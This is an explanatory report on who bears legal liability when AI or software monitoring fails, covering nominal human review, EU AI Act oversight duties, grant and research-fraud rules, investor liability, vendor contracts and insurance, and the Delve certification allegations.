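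### Doctors who signed in batches

Some approvals are nominal from the start. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software identified tests that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the rejections in batches, generally without opening the patient's file.

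Cigna replied that the software only sorted routine claims by their codes, did not use AI, and ran after patients had received treatment. Patients sued in California, arguing among other things that their plans promised a decision by a doctor. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed, ruling on whether the allegations were legally sufficient but not on whether they were true.

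These patients complain of wrongful denials, which are the opposite error to missed misconduct. Patients know when they are denied and can appeal, which is how the practice could become a public scandal. Nobody complains when software wrongly lets a payment through, so a bank or company could rely on nominal approvals for years.

The doctors could have opened the files. But an employer that gives its staff a way to sign fifty decisions at once will struggle to claim that it expected them to consider each one.

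### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it.

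Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *Beyond Automation*, an article about medicine, argues that clinicians also need enough time, information and independence to challenge the machine. On that reading, a deployer that trains its approvers well but gives them only a few seconds per item would not be supporting them adequately.

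The Act puts pressure on the employer that negligence law often does not, because Article 26 concerns how the deployer organises the job and applies even if no one has missed anything yet. An approver with an impossible workload could cite Article 26. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions an auditor could ask, such as how the system logs overrides and whether overseers can override it outside a few predefined situations.

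Much monitoring software may fall outside these rules. A tool that scans staff messages for misconduct could be covered, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. But the entry on credit scoring exempts AI that detects financial fraud, so a bank's payment monitoring is less likely to count as high-risk.

Article 14 is also poorly suited to missed cases. An overseer can override a wrong accusation but has nothing to override when the software raises no alert. To catch these cases, overseers would need access to samples of what the system passed.

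These duties do not apply yet. Bauer reports that the obligations for the listed high-risk uses were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but that an amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the deadline is August 2028.

### Pricing a promise of human review

Bauer also asks how a customer could tell whether a provider's human overseers are effective. The customer can see that a provider has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person could catch a serious error. Bauer proposes that the provider pledge to pay a set sum if the work fails, which would be too expensive for a provider whose overseers were only for show.

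The pledge has to exceed the customer's loss, because the customer cannot always prove that the work failed. In simplified form, the smallest pledge that works, as a multiple *m* of the loss, is:

*m = 1 / (θ(1 − s))*

Here *θ* is the basic chance of proving a failure, and *s* is the share of that chance lost because the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it make the same mistakes. If *θ* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.25, the pledge must be about 1.67 times the loss.

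Courts may refuse to enforce pledges this large. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi*, a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, English law does not enforce an agreed payment for breach of contract if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that keeping capable human reviewers could be such an interest, but that a court will recognise it only if people expect courts to enforce pledges large enough to separate real oversight from pretence. On that assumption, what courts enforce and what the market expects them to enforce depend on each other.

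The main result is that damages can settle at a low level and stay there. With Bauer's figures for England, if people expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, expectations rise until courts enforce four times the loss, but if they expect less, expectations fall until courts award only the loss itself. At that lower level, no pledge can show that human review is real. A long enough withdrawal of insurance could push expectations below 1.77 times the loss, and restoring the insurance would not normally raise them again.

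Computer-checked proofs confirm the core of the mathematics, so any doubts should be about the assumptions. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calibrated the figures instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised this kind of interest. The trap may also be cheap to avoid, because a customer can write the staffing into the contract, for example by requiring a certain number of trained reviewers. Bauer calculates that the trap costs society no more than drafting such terms.

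### Does a human reviewer make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes a more basic objection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight most of them require. The policies can therefore do harm, because an agency can justify using a faulty tool by pointing to the human who checks it. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that human. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public then be able to review its case.

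One reply to Green is that the better rules already require more than a human presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with the EU's older data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An employer might try to satisfy the older rule with someone who rubber-stamps every decision, but Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. This is a good answer on the wording, but in practice regulators have the same problem as Bauer's customers, because certificates and job descriptions are easier to inspect than someone's ability to catch an error.

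Others think better design can fix human review. Htin would treat an employer as negligent if it put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the job around human limits. Such a design could, for example, make reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's result. There is some evidence that design helps. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Those who also saw a traffic-light rating of each answer scored 7.6 percentage points higher. But the rating came from three other AI models, so it gave the doctors a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful.

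Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that case-by-case review is fragile, and think it reaches its limits with AI agents that take many small actions. They propose that the person who deploys an agent should set its rules in advance, including when it must stop and ask a human, and inspect the results afterwards. That person should have to answer for what the agent does even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. By this they mean a moral duty to explain and justify, which is weaker than legal liability. Under their approach, the executive who configured the automated review software would be the first person questioned about a missed case.

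All of these replies are compatible with Green's demand for evidence, which an employer can meet fairly cheaply by planting test cases. If approvers catch three out of ten planted frauds, the employer can give them more time, change the software or stop claiming that a human checks everything.

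## Grant-makers, investors and parent companies

An employer can plant test cases because it controls its own software and staff. Funders usually control neither, and a funder that hands over money and leaves the recipient to spend it has few legal duties. Negligence law generally does not require people to protect strangers from a third party's wrongdoing unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. Company law also protects owners. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution from a chemical plant in Michigan, the US Supreme Court repeated that a parent company is not liable for its subsidiary's acts merely because it owns the subsidiary and picks its directors. The parent is liable for its own acts, such as running the plant itself.

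A funder loses much of this protection if a statute requires it to monitor the recipient, or if it takes part in the business it funds.

### Passing on federal money

Many US federal grants pass through an intermediary, such as a university or state agency, which gives part of the award to another organisation, the subrecipient. *§ 200.332 Requirements for pass-through entities*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires the intermediary to check that the government has not barred the subrecipient from federal funding, and to assess the risk of fraud and rule-breaking. The intermediary must also review the subrecipient's financial and performance reports, make sure that the subrecipient corrects serious problems, and verify that it has had any required audit. Site visits are optional, depending on the risk.

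Federal agencies have no direct legal relationship with subrecipients. *Managing the Award*, a guide from the vendor OpenGrants, explains that if a subrecipient spends $50,000 on something the grant does not cover, the agency disallows the cost in the pass-through entity's records and does not pursue the subrecipient. The pass-through entity then has to try to get the money back.

Software could do much of the monitoring. It can search the government's list of barred organisations every night and compare each report with the budget faster than a grants officer could. The regulation requires a review of the reports but does not specify that a person must do it, and no court or agency appears to have decided whether a review by software would count. But only someone with authority over the grant can make a subrecipient fix a problem. A pass-through entity may sometimes let a federal agency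 follow up audit findings that affect several grants, but the regulation still requires the entity to monitor its own subaward, so it could hardly rely more heavily on a vendor's software.

The regulation lists "new or substantially changed systems" among the risk factors a pass-through entity should consider when assessing a subrecipient. A funder therefore has a reason to look harder at a subrecipient that has just bought an AI tool to check its invoices, at least until the tool has a track record, even though the subrecipient may think the tool has made it safer.

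These rules bind recipients only because each federal agency has adopted them. In 2026 the White House budget office proposed making them directly binding, among many other changes, as Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026) explains. Congress blocked the proposal until December 11, 2026, and NACo's *Senate Funding Bill Delivers a Win for Counties* reports that state and local government groups have asked for a delay until the following September.

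### Private foundations and the tax code

A private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, monitors its grants partly to avoid a tax. Under section 4945 of the US tax code, a grant to an organisation that is not a public charity is normally a "taxable expenditure" unless the foundation exercises "expenditure responsibility". This means the foundation must make all reasonable efforts to see that the recipient spends the money only on the grant's purpose, obtain full reports from the recipient, and report in detail to the Internal Revenue Service.

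Under the Treasury's regulations, the foundation must look into the recipient's history and management before paying, far enough to give a reasonable person confidence that the recipient will use the money properly. The recipient must agree in writing to send yearly reports, keep records and repay anything it misspends. The Treasury states that the foundation is "not an insurer" of what the recipient does, and the foundation does not have to verify the reports independently unless it has reason to doubt them.

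A foundation that skips these steps owes a tax of 20% of the grant, and a further 100% if it does not correct the failure in time. A manager who agreed to the grant knowing that it was taxable owes 5%, up to $10,000, unless the agreement was not wilful and had a reasonable cause. A manager who refuses to agree to a correction can owe 50%, up to $20,000. Managers who relied on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion are normally protected, but no similar rule covers managers who relied on software.

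If Pellworth were an American private foundation, it would need to exercise expenditure responsibility over its $4 million grant because Osier is a company. If it had made no effort to do so, the first tax on the grant would be $800,000. But Pellworth receives yearly accounts and has had no reason to doubt them. If it also made the initial inquiry and obtained the required written promises, it has probably met the standard despite the $338,000 fraud. After learning of the fraud, it would have to take reasonable steps to recover or replace the money, and withhold further payments until Osier gave assurances and took precautions against a repeat. Otherwise it could owe 20% of the lost money, or $67,600.

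| Task | Pass-through entity | Private foundation | Could software do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look into the recipient before paying | Required | Required | It can gather records, but someone must judge them |
| Review the recipient's reports | Required | Required | Mostly |
| Check the reports against other evidence | Depends on the risk | Only with reason to doubt them | Partly, if it has access to outside records |
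| Get problems fixed or money back | Required | Needed to avoid the tax | No |

The foundation's standard suits a funder that sees only reports. If Pellworth had asked for a live feed of Osier's alerts, the repeated invoice number would have appeared on a programme officer's screen, and the IRS could have argued that the foundation had reason to doubt the next set of accounts. One alert with a plausible explanation is weak evidence, but several about the same supplier would be harder to dismiss.

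### Who pays for research fraud

In US health research, the funder keeps the power to judge misconduct but leaves institutions most of the work of finding out about it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is part of the Public Health Service (PHS), whose grants are subject to a research-misconduct rule, 42 CFR Part 93. The rule's opening part, eCFR's *Subpart A—General*, gives the federal health department "ultimate oversight authority". Institutions have an "affirmative duty" to protect the grant money by ensuring the integrity of the research, and primary responsibility for responding to allegations and reporting them. The revised rule's requirements have applied since January 1, 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Final Rule on Research Misconduct Regulations*.

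eCFR's *Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions* requires an official at the institution to assess each allegation promptly. If the allegation is credible and specific enough, the institution holds an inquiry, normally within 90 days, and then has 180 days for any full investigation. A certifying official must also assure the Department of Health and Human Services every year that the institution complies, and Public Health Service bodies may not release research money without that assurance.

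The department's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reviews the institution's work. Under eCFR's *Subpart D—Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, ORI can make its own findings of misconduct and must refer suspected fraud to the Justice Department or another investigator. It can revoke an institution's assurance for substantial or repeated failures. The department may also try to recover the money it spent on work involving misconduct.

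The largest financial liabilities arise under the False Claims Act. It lets the government recover up to three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to make one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle a suit brought by Joseph Thomas, a former employee, who received $33.75 million. The government contended that a technician in Duke's Airway Physiology Laboratory had falsified or invented the results of research on mice, and that false data or statements had affected 30 grants between 2006 and 2018. According to the Department of Justice's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million*, there was no finding on whether Duke was liable.

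Thomas also alleged that the laboratory's directors discovered the technician's fraud and did not disclose it, according to Troutman's *When Research Misconduct Violates the False Claims Act* (2019). Times Higher Education's *Duke to pay $113 million in record research fraud case* (2019) reports a similar claim that Duke officials knew of inconsistencies in the technician's work but did not stop it. If these claims are right, better detection would have helped Duke little, because people there had already seen the warning signs.

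Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed in December 2025 to pay $15 million to settle fraud allegations, and it admitted some of the facts. Its researchers had used six NIH grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Some papers reused one image for different experimental conditions, and others rotated or stretched images. According to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the institute admitted that a supervising researcher "failed to exercise sufficient oversight" and that the grants did not allow the spending. Another researcher had won four grants with applications that discussed an article without disclosing that some of its images and data were misrepresented or duplicated.

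Dana-Farber's admission about oversight is unusual because it concerns the supervisor rather than whoever altered the images. Eugenie Reich, a lawyer for the whistleblower, told Retraction Watch (*Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million*, 2025) that the admission covers a lead researcher who repeatedly fails to supervise and so produces flawed data, even without fraud. On that reading, an institution can have to repay a grant because of poor supervision alone. But this is one side's view of a negotiated text, and no court has endorsed it. More than $8.5 million of the settlement was restitution to the government, whose reviewers had approved the grants.

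### When everyone can screen images and text

Sholto David, the whistleblower in the Dana-Farber case, was an outsider. He blogged about the papers in January 2024 and sued that April. He searched for duplicated images partly by eye and partly with software. Reich said that most of the evidence had been public for a long time. Dana-Farber could have bought the same software and found many of the same images first.

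The law firm Choate (2026) observes that people, some with little or no connection to the scientists they accuse, increasingly use AI tools to identify possible misconduct. It advises that institutions can, and often should, use such tools to screen papers and grant applications before submitting them. WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant* (2025) cites the Dana-Farber settlement as a reason for research institutions to check their applications for misleading statements.

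Part 93's general duties do not require institutions to carry out screening. Most of the detailed procedure starts with an allegation, which UMass Dartmouth's copy of the rule defines as "a disclosure of possible research misconduct" that someone brings directly to an official's attention. A software warning to an author about an image before submission is probably not an allegation. If the warning goes to the university's research integrity officer, the answer is less clear, and the officer would be safer treating a specific, credible warning as an allegation. An officer who decides against an inquiry must keep a record detailed enough for ORI to review the reasons. US banks no longer have to document a decision not to report a customer, so a university could have more paperwork per alert than a bank.

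This gives a cautious university some reason not to screen, but that reason weakens as the tools become common. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, a court might find a university negligent for not running a cheap image check, even if many others didn't run one either.

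The False Claims Act requires at least reckless disregard, so a university that only skipped the check would probably not be liable. A university that ran it, saw a duplicated image and still cited the paper in a grant application would be at much greater risk of liability. Part 93 normally covers only misconduct from the six years before an allegation, but it can also apply to an older paper if researchers cite the falsified part in a new application for their own possible benefit.

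Image tools would not have caught everything, because they look for copied or altered pictures, and a technician can falsify measurements from mice without copying or altering any. A university that passes an application because its images look original still knows little about whether the measurements are real.

NIH (2026) will not consider applications that AI has substantially developed, and if it detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the matter to ORI, according to the University of Maine's *NIH Notice*. But software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and Part 93 defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, which AI-written text need not involve. If NIH cancelled a grant because a detector labelled the application AI-written, it could not blame the detector, just as the government could not blame ChatGPT in the humanities grants case.

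Screening by the funder could also weaken its claim against the institution. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that breaking a rule supports a False Claims Act case only if the violation mattered to the government's decision to pay. If officials actually knew of the violation and paid in full anyway, that is strong evidence that it did not matter. A score that nobody at NIH read is unlikely to count as actual knowledge. But if a programme officer opened an alert about a duplicated image and then approved the grant, the institution's lawyers would use that to argue that the duplication did not matter to the decision.

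### Owners who help to run the business

Investors can also be liable under the False Claims Act because it covers anyone who causes a false claim. In 2012, the private equity firm H.I.G. bought South Bay Mental Health Center, which ran clinics in Massachusetts. A former employee later sued under the federal Act and its state equivalent, alleging that South Bay had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, for treatment by unlicensed and unsupervised staff.

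In May 2021 Judge Patti Saris refused to end the claims against H.I.G. before trial. She reasoned that its people held most of the board seats at South Bay's parent company and took part in running the clinics, so the firm could have fixed the violations but had not. H.I.G. settled that October for $19.95 million, and South Bay's former management paid another $5.05 million.

According to the Justice Department, Patient Care America, a Florida pharmacy, paid kickbacks to marketers who found military patients for its expensive pain creams, scar creams and vitamins, whether or not the patients needed them. The pharmacy's owner, the private equity firm Riordan, Lewis & Haden, managed it for the firm's investors and allegedly agreed to the plan and financed the payments. In 2019 the pharmacy and the firm together paid about $21 million.

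H.I.G.'s case is more worrying for an investor who relies on monitoring software, because nobody had to show that the firm designed the false billing. But both firms settled, so no jury decided what either knew.

English courts ask similar questions about parent companies. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let about 1,800 Zambian villagers sue a British mining group over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. Lord Briggs explained that a parent's duty of care depends on how far it takes over, supervises or advises on the subsidiary's operations. He added that a parent may owe a duty if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it does not. A group that advertises AI monitoring of all its subsidiaries might therefore owe a duty because of that claim. The subsidiary would still have its own duties, as Merrill Lynch did when its parent ran the monitoring.

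### The investor who missed someone else's fraud

The American firm B. Riley Financial lost far more than H.I.G. paid, but its outside directors were not held accountable for the loss. In 2023 the firm helped buy Franchise Group, which owned chains such as The Vitamin Shoppe, and take it off the stock market, committing $216.5 million to the purchase. It had also lent about $201 million to a firm founded by Brian Kahn, who led Franchise Group.

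That November the co-founder of Prophecy Asset Management, a separate company linked to Kahn, pleaded guilty to conspiring to hide $294 million of losses from investors. The press soon described Kahn as a co-conspirator. Franchise Group went bankrupt a year later, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million.

A shareholder sued B. Riley's directors for failing in their duty of oversight. He argued that lawsuits about similar conduct between 2020 and 2022 should have warned them about Kahn. He also complained that they approved the deal after a meeting that lasted little more than an hour, where they saw outdated projections. Three days earlier, Franchise Group had released new projections that cut its expected 2023 earnings by nearly 30%.

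In March 2026, Vice Chancellor Will dismissed the suit in *Marchner v. Riley*. She held that the directors had "no duty to monitor the internal compliance of a separate company". She also found that the shareholder's argument that they should have known was not enough to show bad faith. The weak projections and risky loans were business risks, not signs of illegality. When the fraud at Prophecy emerged, the board's audit committee had two law firms in turn investigate B. Riley's own involvement. Will thought the shareholder was at worst describing careless research into an investment, and B. Riley's charter exempts its directors from paying damages for carelessness.

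Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* concludes from the ruling that directors' oversight duties do not extend to detecting misconduct by third parties, even when the company has a lot of money at stake. That is a fair reading, but the ruling protects fewer people than it might seem to. Will assessed only five outside directors, because the defendants did not contest that three others, including the founder Bryant Riley, could not decide impartially whether to sue. In December 2025 a federal judge had also let investors pursue certain claims against the company and Riley over their public statements. B. Riley also did not own Prophecy, and directors would find it harder to argue that compliance was someone else's responsibility if their company's own subsidiary had committed the fraud.

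### What monitoring does to a funder's position

These cases suggest that a funder's exposure rises with its control over the recipient and its knowledge of what the recipient is doing. This would explain why H.I.G. paid and B. Riley's outside directors did not. But no court has stated it as a general rule, and several of the cases ended in settlements.

A monitoring tool increases both control and knowledge. Suppose a private equity firm owns twelve clinics and installs software in them that alerts the firm whenever a therapist without a current licence treats a patient. The firm now receives information that used to reach only the clinic's manager. If it can also order the clinic to stop billing, it has the kind of power Saris described. A firm that leaves those alerts unread may be worse off than one that never bought the software, because a whistleblower's lawyer can use the log to show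 when each warning arrived.

Funders still have reason to look for misconduct. Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge under the False Claims Act, and a pass-through entity breaks the rules if it does not monitor at all. Fraud also wastes the funder's money even when the funder has done nothing wrong. But a funder that can choose how closely to monitor can ask for an outside audit and the results of tests on the recipient's software, and leave the daily alerts to the recipient. If it wants to receive the alerts itself, it needs someone with the time to read them and the authority to stop a payment.

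A court might ask why Pellworth never used its right to audit Osier, since an audit right is a form of control. A foundation that had seen no red flag would have a reasonable answer. Pellworth would find it harder to defend not asking how Osier had tested its monitoring tool, because an honest answer would have revealed that Osier had not tested it.

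## Software vendors and outside certifiers

If Osier's chief executive tried to recover the stolen $338,000 from the company that sold him the monitoring tool, the vendor would reply that the tool scored every invoice, that he kept the threshold at 80, and that he declined a test that might have exposed the problem. Contracts usually limit what even a customer with a better case can recover.

Statutes and negligence law mostly determine who answers to the regulator or the victim, while the contract with the vendor mostly determines who reimburses whom afterwards. Bank of America had to settle with OFAC over its vendor's faulty sanctions list, regardless of what it could later claim from the vendor.

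### What the contract pays back

Vendors typically warrant that their software will work substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation gives no detection rate, a missed fraud may not breach that warranty. A buyer with enough bargaining power can ask for testable promises, such as that the software will load every payment record and flag 90% of an agreed set of past frauds.

Even if the vendor breaks its promise, a liability cap limits what it pays, often to the fees for the previous 12 months. Suppose a bank pays $400,000 a year for monitoring software that wrongly ignores one type of payment. The regulator fines the bank $30 million. The bank also spends $4 million re-examining old payments and $2 million on lawyers. If the law does not let it pass on the fine, it recovers:

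*min($6 million, $400,000) = $400,000*

That is 1.1% of its $36 million loss. Tripling the cap would raise the share to 3.3%, and removing the cap would raise it to 16.7%, if the vendor could pay.

Vendors have a reason to insist on caps. If each customer had a 1% chance a year of losing $36 million in this way, covering the losses in full would cost the vendor an average of $360,000 per customer a year, or 90% of the fee. Many customers could also lose money at the same time, because one programming error can affect every bank that uses the product.

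Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a cap. In *St Albans v ICL*, an English case from the 1990s, a software error made a council overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. The supplier's standard contract capped its liability at £100,000. The judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance, and the Court of Appeal agreed. A large bank that negotiated its own contract would find it harder to argue that a cap was unreasonable.

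In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a company that monitored a Manhattan skyscraper's fire alarms received signals of a fire, but its dispatcher ignored them after a confused phone call with the building's engineer. New York's highest court held that the contract protected the company against claims of ordinary negligence but not gross negligence, and left a jury to decide whether the dispatcher had been grossly negligent. By analogy, a vendor that knew its software was dropping payments and told nobody might lose the protection of its liability cap.

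An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss if a specified event happens. Software vendors commonly indemnify customers against claims that the product infringes a patent or copyright, but are much less willing to cover losses from misconduct the software misses. Some contracts require the customer to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from the customer's use of the software.

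Audit rights have no cash value, but they are useful to an overseer because they let a customer inspect the vendor's tests and records before anything goes wrong. Abarca failed to do this when he relied on his supplier's letter. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to include such rights in contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions.

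### Penalties that nobody else may pay

Regulators want penalties to hurt the firm or person they punish. The UK's FCA therefore forbids firms from insuring against its fines or paying a fine it imposes on an employee. In the US, a bank generally may not reimburse its officers, directly or through insurance, for penalties imposed by a federal banking agency. Defendants who settle SEC lawsuits normally agree not to seek reimbursement of a penalty "from any source", which would include a software vendor.

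English judges have reached a similar result without a specific rule. The supermarket chain Safeway agreed to pay a competition penalty and then sued the directors and employees it blamed. In 2010 the Court of Appeal stopped the claim because the law had made Safeway itself responsible for the breach. A company that was strictly liable though blameless might have a better argument, but an overseer penalised for its own poor supervision would struggle to recover the money from others.

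These restrictions do not normally cover legal fees, the cost of re-examining old records or compensation for customers. A payment's label does not always determine whether they apply. In 2021 New York's highest court held that the investment bank Bear Stearns had not paid a "penalty", as its insurance policy used the term, when it paid $140 million to settle with the SEC, because the money represented the profits of the bank's customers. An overseer negotiating a settlement therefore has reason to care how the regulator divides the total.

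### What directors' insurers say about AI

Directors' and officers' insurance pays to defend executives and often to settle claims against them. Boeing's directors relied on it for their settlement over the 737 MAX crashes. Many policies do not mention AI, so a claim that directors neglected a monitoring tool would normally fall under the usual terms.

Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion, for directors' and officers' policies among others, that applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. It specifically lists inadequate AI policies and procedures. If a company with this exclusion relied on AI to scan its invoices, its directors might have to defend an oversight claim with their own money or the company's. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley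 had asked US regulators to allow AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

Other insurers see a market in covering AI failures. Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched cover in 2025 for AI tools that perform worse than expected, such as a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A similar policy for monitoring software could pay out when the software became less accurate, but only if someone had measured how much misconduct it caught at the start.

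### Suing the vendor directly

People harmed by a tool can sometimes avoid these contracts by suing the vendor directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers that used Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

American discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday was an agent because its customers had allegedly handed it the traditional task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She distinguished software that only carries out an employer's instructions from a tool that was "participating in the decision-making process". In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

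Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that on June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software used signs such as employment gaps to identify disabled applicants. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday had argued that California's law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it. Lin had called that position "odd" at a hearing, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

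Workday denies discriminating and says its technology considers only job qualifications. No court appears to have decided whether the tools discriminate or whether Workday was the employers' agent. If Workday was their agent, the employers would also remain responsible, and their contracts with Workday would help determine how any damages are shared.

The agency argument is weaker when software misses misconduct. The Bank Secrecy Act provision that FinCEN used against Haider does not normally cover a software supplier, even though monitoring software performs a task that bank staff used to do. A fraud victim would instead have to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care, which is difficult when the loss is purely financial and the vendor had never dealt with them.

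Governments can more easily pursue a vendor over its advertising. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to American schools, had exaggerated what the scanners could detect. The FTC described a seven-inch knife that passed through a scanner and was then used to stab a student. Evolv settled without paying a fine, but had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

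Two US states brought a broader case on November 23, 2026. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) describes their allegations that SpaceX and related companies called the Grok chatbot safe while it produced sexualised images of adults and children without consent. Virginia relies entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also challenges the product's design. Virginia's approach would suit a case against a vendor that advertised a detection rate it had never measured, though penalties in such cases do not necessarily compensate the vendor's customers.

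### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It expressly covers software, including AI, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one when the claimant shows that it is likely. A vendor cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person.

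The directive would still help few victims of missed misconduct. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. It also excludes purely financial losses, such as a bank's fine, an investor's loss or the money Osier paid its sham supplier.

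Software meant to protect people from physical harm is different. If a care home's AI camera fails to flag repeated assaults, an injured resident could argue that the software was defective because it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The vendor would probably answer that the attacker caused the injury, so the resident would have to show that a working camera would have prevented at least some of the injury.

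The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Contracts and national law therefore still largely determine who is liable for financial losses.

### Delve and the security certificates

An overseer that cannot test a vendor's system often relies on an outside certificate. American software buyers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Delve, founded in 2023 by Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, sold AI software that it promised would speed up getting these reports. Investors valued the company at about $300 million.

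In March 2026, an anonymous customer of Delve alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company gave customers ready-made records of board meetings and security tests that had never happened. The customer also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the auditors rubber-stamped them. The evidence included a leaked spreadsheet and audit reports. A later lawsuit alleged at least 494 fabricated reports.

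Delve denied this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* said that the company did not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and gave the opinions. It described the board minutes as templates that customers were responsible for reviewing and changing. If auditors did the tests, similar wording would prove little, because companies following the same standard often describe their controls alike, though identical tests and conclusions would be harder to explain.

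In April Delve apologised for falling short of its own standards. Kaushik announced in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting automation that interacted with audits, and offering customers free re-audits. He also said that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences and stolen the audit-tracking spreadsheet. His account of the theft supports the spreadsheet's authenticity, though he accused the anonymous writer of inventing claims and taking data out of context. The removal of auditors is also hard to reconcile with Delve's earlier description of them as established firms.

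Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Hills reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Kocalar called the split "parting ways", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). No court or regulator appears to have decided whether Delve committed fraud.

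### What Delve's customers could still rely on

A customer's security duties did not pass to Delve or its auditors. SOC 2 is voluntary, but US health-privacy law and EU data protection law are mandatory, and a customer that broke them could not defend itself just by producing a certificate. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) took a sensible approach for a customer by stating that Scape's security controls existed and worked independently of Delve. If Scape can prove this, its security remains intact despite the loss of its certificate.

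Customers that knowingly accepted false records are in a worse position. DeepDelver's employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them, and DeepDelver admits that sending them out meant they would "technically be lying about our security". Delve had cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added a second certification and a penetration test, so a cap of one year's fees would limit a claim to $6,000. Proof of fraud could defeat the cap, but Delve would point out that this customer had not been deceived about its own policies.

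Companies that relied on a certificate issued to another company have an even weaker claim. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on their client's accounts. Judge Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many American states now allow somewhat wider negligence claims. The court did let the lender pursue a fraud claim, because accountants who certify something without any real knowledge of it may be committing fraud. An auditor who signed a SOC 2 report without testing anything could face the same argument.

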